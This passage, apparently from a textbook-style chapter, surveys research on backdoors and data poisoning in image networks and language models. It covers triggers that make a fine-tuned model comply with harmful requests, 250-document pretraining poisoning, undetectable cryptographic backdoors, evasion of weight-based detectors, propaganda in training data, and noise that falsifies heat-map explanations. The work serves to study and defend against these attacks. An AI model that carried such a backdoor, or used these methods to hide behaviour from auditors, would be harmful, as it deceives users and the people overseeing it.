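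It may seem odd that a network would learn anything from changes that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs are full of faint patterns that really do predict the label. In their definition, with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that on average it points towards the right label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

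E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Suppose a fine texture makes certain pixels one brightness level lighter in dog photographs and one level darker in cat photographs. The texture is useful for telling dogs from cats, but it is not robust. Darkening those pixels by two levels turns a dog's texture into a cat's, though a person would still see a dog.

To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a different class for each training image. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered images looked like the original photographs with wrong labels. They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified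 version of a much larger collection.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call a normal dog a cat. A network that followed the visible shapes would get almost no answers right, and one that guessed would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks could reach 43.7% only by following the faint alterations, which pointed to the same classes in normal photographs. In the version with random labels, visible features can keep a slight correlation with the new labels, so they may explain a little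 of the accuracy in that version.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirmed that networks trained on images that appear mislabelled can do well on normal ones. It also describes adversarial examples that don't use the features behind this result, so those features explain only some adversarial examples. Their existence is enough for poisoning, because a reviewer judges a training image by its shapes, while the network may learn mostly from something else in it. Ilyas and colleagues similarly concluded that as long as models rely on these features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

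### SentiNet: using a heat map to pick a suspect

A sticker is much easier to see than a faint texture, so a heat map should be able to locate it. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) used this idea to build a detector, *SentiNet*. They reasoned that a trigger that works on any image must overpower the rest of the picture, which makes it detectable.

For each incoming image, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM heat map and cuts out the region that most influenced the model's answer. It pastes this region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many switch to that answer. An ordinary object rarely has this effect, but a large cut-out may cause mistakes by covering what is underneath. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents. If the original region changes most answers and the noise changes few, the image is probably an attack. Chou and colleagues set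 the boundary between normal and suspicious results from clean images alone, so the detector doesn't need examples of attacks.

On a backdoored face-recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 attacks that had fooled the network, with one false alarm among 400 ordinary faces. It did worse on the stop-sign network from *BadNets*, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and raised a false alarm on 19 of 145 ordinary stop signs. Chou and colleagues think the sign network's coarser heat maps were the reason, because they often made the cut-out include parts of the image unrelated to the sticker.

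The pasting step makes SentiNet more convincing than a heat map alone because it tests the suspected region much as Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the copyright tag.

Chou and colleagues also tried to fool their own detector. By adding faint noise to a whole image, they could produce almost any heat map they wanted. When they confined the noise to the sticker, they couldn't move the bright region elsewhere, and shrinking the region made the sticker less effective. But they ran these tests on a network that hadn't been trained to produce misleading heat maps, and an attacker who controls the training can do that too.

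### Seven explanation methods and 36 backdoored networks

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used backdoors to test explanations. If adding a yellow square to any picture makes a network label it a tench (a kind of fish), then the square caused the label, and an accurate heat map should highlight it. In one example, a square in the corner made the network label a photograph of a harvester a tench, but the heat map highlighted the hay.

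Lin and colleagues poisoned three image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) to make 36 backdoored versions. The trigger in half of them was a grey square, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. They tested seven methods on 100 images. Four use gradients: the input gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two. The other three, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME, alter the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, and feature ablation changes fixed blocks of it.

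They drew a box around the highlighted area and scored it in two main ways. The overlap is the area that this box shares with the true trigger's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The recovery rate comes from replacing everything inside the box with the original picture and checking whether the network returns to the correct label. These are the results for VGG-16 with the square in the corner:

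| Method | Overlap, 20-pixel square | Recovery, 20-pixel square | Overlap, 60-pixel square | Recovery, 60-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 | 24% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.66 | 88% | 0.28 | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 63% | 0.22 | 24% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 88% | 0.37 | 37% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 65% | 0.54 | 45% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 94% | 0.50 | 64% |
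| LIME | 0.56 | 98% | 0.43 | 60% |

All seven methods recovered fewer images here when the square was large, even though a bigger sticker is easier for a person to see. Lin and colleagues found that the input gradient on VGG-16 highlighted only the edges of a large square, so most of the square stayed in the picture after the repair and still triggered the backdoor. But on AlexNet with randomly placed squares, the input gradient's recovery rate rose from 88% to 98% as the square grew.

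Lin and colleagues were probably too generous to LIME when they concluded that it was the only method that could reveal the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several targets, often 100%. But a box around the entire image would also score 100%, because the repair would put the original picture back. For triggers that differed in shape, LIME's overlap was only 0.13 to 0.18. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 shows the same problem, with a recovery rate of 100% for the small corner square and an overlap of 0.16. A box like that contains the trigger and a lot of unrelated image, so a reviewer would still have to work out which part matters.

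### When the trigger is missing or spread out

Lin and colleagues explained only images that contained the trigger. SentiNet also needs a triggered image, so it inspects images as they reach a deployed system. An auditor who examines the network before deployment normally has only clean images, and heat maps of those images can't show the sticker, just as the clean rows in the two-weight example didn't show the mark.

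Some auditors try to reconstruct the trigger instead. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used tool, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images to each class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the tool reports a backdoor. This works well for patches but can miss triggers that cover the whole picture, such as a faintly blended second image or a slight warping.

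Heat maps have the same difficulty with spread-out triggers. SentiNet assumes that the trigger is small and in one piece. A blended or warped trigger has no such region to cut out, and a heat map of it would be about as hard to read as those for the blurred X-rays. Better tools might find a spread-out trigger, or one absent from the test images, but whether any tool could find every backdoor is a mathematical question.

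### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest contractor could make the classifier approve any application if the customer changes a few of the least significant digits of the requested amount, and then sell this service.

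In their definition, the dishonest training procedure returns a network and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the network's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell networks made this way from honestly trained ones, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size.

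Their first construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The contractor adds a component that changes the network's answer when the input contains a valid signature. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original.

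Another construction makes the backdoor undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The contractor draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure, then trains the rest of the network honestly on clean data. To detect the structure, the auditor would have to solve a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

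This applies to heat maps, because a program that computes them in reasonable time is an efficient program. If heat maps of clean images could reliably distinguish these networks from ones without a backdoor, they would break the cryptographic assumption. The proof doesn't rule out that a heat map could reveal the backdoor when the input already contains the trigger.

The 2022 results for auditors with full access covered only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the lattice construction could find stronger adversarial examples than someone with it. Two results from 2026 go further than those from 2022.

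Choudhary and colleagues extended the idea to image classifiers that people use in practice. They take a trained network, change a few weights in its last layers and hide the change under random noise. They prove that distinguishing the altered network from a clean one with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible in this setting. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, and three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than chance. However, the altered network loses 1.5 to 8.5 points of accuracy on clean images, and a buyer who knows the original's accuracy might notice the larger losses.

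Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a more restricted group of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Under these conditions, the weights of honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor is unusual in that its owner knows a vector z such that x and x + z get nearly the same output for any input x, although the two inputs may look quite different. Honest networks also have such pairs, so their existence doesn't prove that a network is backdoored. Finding a pair without knowing the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

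### Why poisoned data is a weaker tool

In all of these constructions, the attacker builds the network or tampers with the random numbers behind it. Someone who only slips examples into a training set has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, because known statistical tests can find traces of it. Kaneko (2026) turned a related idea into a proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

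Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker teaches the network V through the labels of the poisoned examples. After training, anyone can estimate V(x) by checking whether the network gives the attacker's output on x. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a share ε₀ of ordinary ones, this estimate is wrong with probability

ε₁·Pr(V = 1) + ε₀·Pr(V = 0)

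So planting a backdoor this way is the same thing as learning to recognise its trigger. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good trigger detector. If the trigger is too complicated for anyone to learn, the network can't learn it either, and the attack fails. (In the two-weight example, one poisoned row was enough to plant the backdoor, and one row known to be poisoned is enough to reconstruct it.)

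Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning language models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, a list contained the trigger if the number at one hidden position was at least 512. After 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recognised it with 85% to 93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in the style of a cipher. Under that rule, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, even though the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

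The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tried generating them with a trigger-reconstruction tool. This worked for triggers requiring up to eight phrases together, though for most of these the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten phrases, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised against a secret key. Many clean-label attacks probably fall outside it too, since they alter the images, not the labels.

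Some practical evidence supports Kaneko's side. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights of each of the 14 ordinary backdoored language models tested. But an attacker who also controlled the training objective evaded this method by adding a penalty for being detectable by it, and the backdoor was not weakened. So whether a backdoor can stay hidden depends a lot on how much of the training the attacker controls.

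### Guarantees without detection

If some backdoors can't be found, a defender can try to make them harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could supply the random numbers for training themselves and demand a proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure. This takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't suit customers who also want the contractor's expertise in designing the procedure. They also analyse adding random noise to every input to drown out the trigger, but the defender needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. They prove that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training on clean data, so that defence is less dependable.

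Certified defences against poisoning offer a guarantee for individual predictions. A simple version splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and lets them vote. A poisoned example can influence only the network that saw it. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then changing m training examples can't change the result as long as

m < (n₁ − n₂)/2

Suppose 100 networks vote on a stop sign with a sticker, and 70 say "stop", 20 "speed limit" and 10 "warning". The answer would still have been "stop" if any 24 poisoned examples had been left out of the training data, whatever they contained. This holds even if nobody finds the poisoned examples or knows what the trigger looks like.

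Other versions train on random samples of the data and add noise to the images or labels. The guarantee then depends on how many examples the attacker changed and by how much. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) note that earlier certificates worked only for particular kinds of noise and attack. Their method computes a certificate for many combinations of the two, with separate limits on the number of altered examples and on the changes to each image, each label and the test input.

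The guarantees cover much less than the attack on road signs would require. If the 8,612 sign images were split into 100 parts, each network would learn from only about 86 of them and would probably be much less accurate. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues poisoned 10% or more of the training set, and at that rate practically every part would contain poisoned images. The defender also has to run the training, so a certificate can't help a customer who receives finished weights from a contractor.

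## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison a large language model trained on 260 billion tokens. Such a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Gu and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training images in the digit experiment of *BadNets*, but nobody who posts pages on the web could supply 10% of a large language model's training text. Earlier research on poisoning these collections assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, for example 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

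### 72 models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

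Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The payload, or the behaviour that the trigger switches on, was therefore to output gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

They had the models continue 300 texts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens, it is

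exp(−(1/T)·Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token were a random pick from 50 equally likely ones, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably worse.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The same was true with 500, and the backdoor then appeared at even more similar stages of training across the sizes. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each training set:

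| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

### Why the share hardly mattered

In the table, the larger models also have larger training sets. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poison. But the smaller models trained on half or twice the usual data gave similar results, and a second experiment varied the share of poisoned examples directly. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training. The new trigger made the model switch from English to German. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many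 of them the model had seen, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

The two-weight model suggests a reason. With a penalty on large weights and plenty of clean rows, the mark's weight depended on the number of poisoned rows but hardly on the number of clean ones. Every clean row had a zero in the mark's column, so its error was the same whatever weight the mark had. Something similar probably holds for a rare trigger phrase. Almost no clean document contains it, so training on clean documents does little to change what the model does after it.

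The comparison isn't exact, because a language model uses the same weights for many purposes, and training on clean text can accidentally weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly fell.

How the poisoned examples were spread across batches also mattered somewhat. A training algorithm updates the model's weights once per batch. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model had to see more of them in total before the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates involving the poison. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge collection would get this spacing without having to arrange it.

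### Poisoned fine-tuning data

After the main training, developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it a useful assistant that refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar phrase in its place.

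They repeated this on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also gave that model the German backdoor. The German backdoor reached a success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. A formula they fitted to these results is

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(bᵐ), with b ≈ 0.9

where n is the size of the set and m the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for m at a success rate A gives

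m = log[ log(n/2) / log(1/A) ] / log(1/b)

The formula depends on the size of the set only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Increasing the set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the m needed for 80% success by about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond it.

Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. At the lowest rate tested on GPT-3.5-turbo, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% attack success rate, and at the highest it needed 20. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

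### Larger models and more complex behaviour

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size", although the trade site ExecutiveGov reported this. They also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation, would need more poisoned documents.

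They also did not show that a backdoor planted in the main training would survive the developer's later safety training. Their small test suggests it might not. They fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a developer who doesn't know the payload can't do. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on larger models in which backdoors persisted through safety training, though the researchers had not planted those in the main training.

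A demonstration from July 2026 suggests that a more harmful payload doesn't always require more poisoned examples, at least in fine-tuning. Digital Trends reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The attack took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

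### False medical facts without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to spread a false belief doesn't need a trigger, because people will ask about the topic anyway. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by a US government patient-safety service. The false text replaced 0.001% of the training tokens. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

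The benchmarks probably missed the poison because hardly any of their questions were about the poisoned topics. An ordinary test set missed the stop-sign sticker for much the same reason. Unlike with a backdoor, though, a tester doesn't have to guess a secret phrase. She can find a false belief about vaccines, for example, by asking about vaccines. But medicine has many topics, and she would have to ask about the right one and know the correct answer.

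Alber and colleagues automated this check with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. Their program compared the model's output with the graph and caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although about a fifth of what it flagged was not harmful. Because the program examines only the output, it can catch errors whether they came from an attacker, an honest mistake on a website or the model itself. But it needs a good database for the subject, and most subjects have nothing comparable.

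Someone with access to the weights can insert false facts without any poisoned text. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported doing this by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The paper tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

A fixed number of documents was enough for the gibberish, but it probably would not be enough for a false belief. Clean documents almost never contain an attacker's trigger, but some discuss vaccines, and most of those contradict the false claim, so the balance between true and false text on the topic probably matters. The nearest evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models favour a particular country, politician or religion. In its tests without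 a trigger, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack also survived all eleven filters and other defences applied to the data.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the results described so far, clean data either made no difference or weakened the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor formed only after they added clean data.

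In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A copy trained on this mixture answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the extra training time doesn't explain the result.

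The other experiments followed the same pattern. In one, the poison was obsolete American bird names, which can lead a model to write like someone from the 19th century. In another, the poison was answers that cheated on their grading criteria, paired with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Clarke and colleagues then asked general questions under the same instruction and counted the misaligned answers, such as harmful ones. The last experiment used a small image network and handwritten digits. The poison was digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the patch would also make the network label other digits as 7.

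| What the trigger produced | Poison without contrasting clean examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with a request for numbers. Either one could therefore account for the hidden tendency towards German, and training mostly ties the tendency to the request. Ordinary conversation contains no such request, so the tendency doesn't appear. The clean lists contain the same kind of request without the tendency, which leaves only the name to account for it.

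The two-weight model behaves similarly. Without clean rows, its loss is m(w₂ − w₁ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₂ = w₁ + 1. A slight penalty on large weights then gives w₁ = −½ and w₂ = ½, so x₁ and the mark each account for half of the false label. Adding the clean rows forces w₁ back to 1 and raises the mark's weight from ½ to 2.

Clarke and colleagues propose a slightly richer regression model, in which the trigger produces a fraction L of the planted trait:

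L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists attaching the trait to the task or to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76.

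As n꜀ grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This would fit the results of Souly and colleagues. In their main training runs, clean text always vastly outnumbered the poison, so more clean text could hardly sharpen the contrast. In their Llama experiment, for every poisoned question they deliberately included one harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. But Clarke and colleagues designed the formula for fine-tuning and treat it as a simplified hypothesis. It can't explain why one of their models, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

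The effect depends on the kind of clean examples used. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model on a suspicious batch of data alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with similar data from a trustworthy source. Apart from the digit network, the experiments involved two small language models, and most used the name Michael as the trigger, so it isn't clear how often this would happen in a commercial training run.

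### Propaganda in training data and in search results

The best evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory involves propaganda. The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, DFRLab, concludes that the network almost certainly aims to shape the answers of certain language models. DFRLab found the network's text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training, and also found other signs that models had taken in the text.

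The presence of a page in the archive doesn't establish that a model learned its claims, since developers filter what they take. A chatbot's answers may not establish this either, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. ExecutiveGov mentions that popular ones cite sites associated with the Pravda network. Such a citation shows that the software retrieved the page and added its text to the prompt, but the weights may contain nothing of it. A tester can check whether the model learned the claim by switching the search off and asking again. An operator can block a website from search results within minutes, but has to train the model further to remove a claim the model has learned.

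Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions that change what the model does. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of clinical uses, argues that this risk is often more pressing than poisoned training data when a tool retrieves documents or acts as an agent.

There is stronger evidence that models have learned from Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced state-coordinated text from open training collections through training experiments to the answers of commercial models. State-produced news is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia in a typical Chinese-language training set, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, an account of the same research. The commercial models could also reproduce phrases that are common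 in training data of this kind, which suggests that their developers had not filtered it all out. A government that controls a country's press can thus influence a model through its usual publishing, even if it doesn't intend to.

Some opponents of AI now want to poison models in protest. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes people who hope to fill the web with misleading text, and artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade before posting them. According to the article, commercial models are hard to poison this way because companies filter and review their data. The specialised models used by hospitals and banks may be easier targets, since they are often trained on narrower data with fewer checks.

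### Looking for the trigger after training

None of these cases involves a known backdoor. But someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, and a backdoored model's explanations of its answers may not mention the trigger. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of triggers in models' outputs and weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner based on three such traces. First, the trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next token, handles the trigger almost separately from the rest, and the output becomes much less random. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the researchers prompted such a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often reproduced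 fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Third, an incomplete or garbled trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects memorised fragments, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. It also works best if the trigger always produces the same response. The gibberish backdoor might be hard to detect because its trigger makes the output more random.

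A trigger is harder to find when it is a topic rather than a specific phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers gave a model a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. To test whether the model would leak its trigger, they had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and that question would not have activated it.

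Khilar's method, which named an exact token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases but failed against attackers who knew the test, doesn't run the suspect model at all. It requires the original model from which someone made the suspect by fine-tuning, and a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same original. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted version in one part of the network, and x(k) is the signal that token k normally sends into that part, then the length of ΔW·x(k) measures how much the fine-tuning changed the network's reaction to the token. Call this σ(k). It is a poor guide by itself, because any two harmless versions rank the tokens in much the same order. Khilar therefore compares it with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the same quantity among the harmless versions:

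z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method discards punctuation and very short fragments, then reports the token with the highest z anywhere in the early layers. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In one comparison, the method succeeded in all three cases with this correction and in none without it.

These models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Khilar considers performance on larger ones the most important open question.

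Even when this method correctly names the trigger, it doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method also named the trigger in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. The paper split the models' internal activity into separate features. Some of these identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing the switch required removing other features, which carried the signal onward through the network.

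## Invisible noise that changes a heat map but not the label

An attacker can mislead an analyst without poisoning the network or giving it a backdoor, by altering only the image the analyst is about to examine. Most adversarial examples change the label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at a conference in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou looked for ones that keep the label but change the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek know of no earlier adversarial attack on explanations. One example in the paper is a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If invisible noise can move the bright region, she may choose the wrong place even though the diagnosis is right.

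### The same label from different pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly. They let each pixel value change by at most ε brightness levels out of 255 and required the label to stay the same. They attacked the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. One version reduced the importance of the heat map's brightest pixels, and another moved the map's centre of brightness as far as possible. A third brightened a chosen region, and with ε = 8 it moved the heat map for a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

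They compared heat maps in two ways. Rank correlation measures how closely the pixels keep their original order of importance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The other measure is the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that remain in the top 1,000 after the noise is added.

When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels, less than 30% of the heat map's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The 30% figure overstates the damage, because the noise mostly reshuffled bright pixels within the same areas and hardly changed the heat map's overall shape. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, and the attack on the centre of brightness moved the bright areas. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

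Influence rankings of training images were vulnerable too. The researchers used a network that told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy and attacked 200 test images. With ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the full rankings before and after the attack were practically unrelated. In one case the network became more confident in its correct label of sunflower, but the top-ranked training images were now pink and red roses. Random noise had a much milder effect, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8.

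### Choosing what the heat map shows

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the false heat map in advance. Let g(x) be the network's outputs for all classes, h(x) the heat map and t the map the attacker wants. The altered image x′ has to satisfy

g(x′) ≈ g(x) and h(x′) ≈ t

and the difference between x′ and x must be too small to notice. The first condition is stricter than keeping the label, because the probabilities of all the other classes have to stay about the same as well. An analyst who monitors the network's confidence would see nothing unusual.

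In "Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame", Dombrowski and colleagues tested six methods on the image network VGG-16: the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data. For each method they picked 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair until its heat map resembled the other's. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog a heat map like that of a cat photograph. In another demonstration, the heat map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

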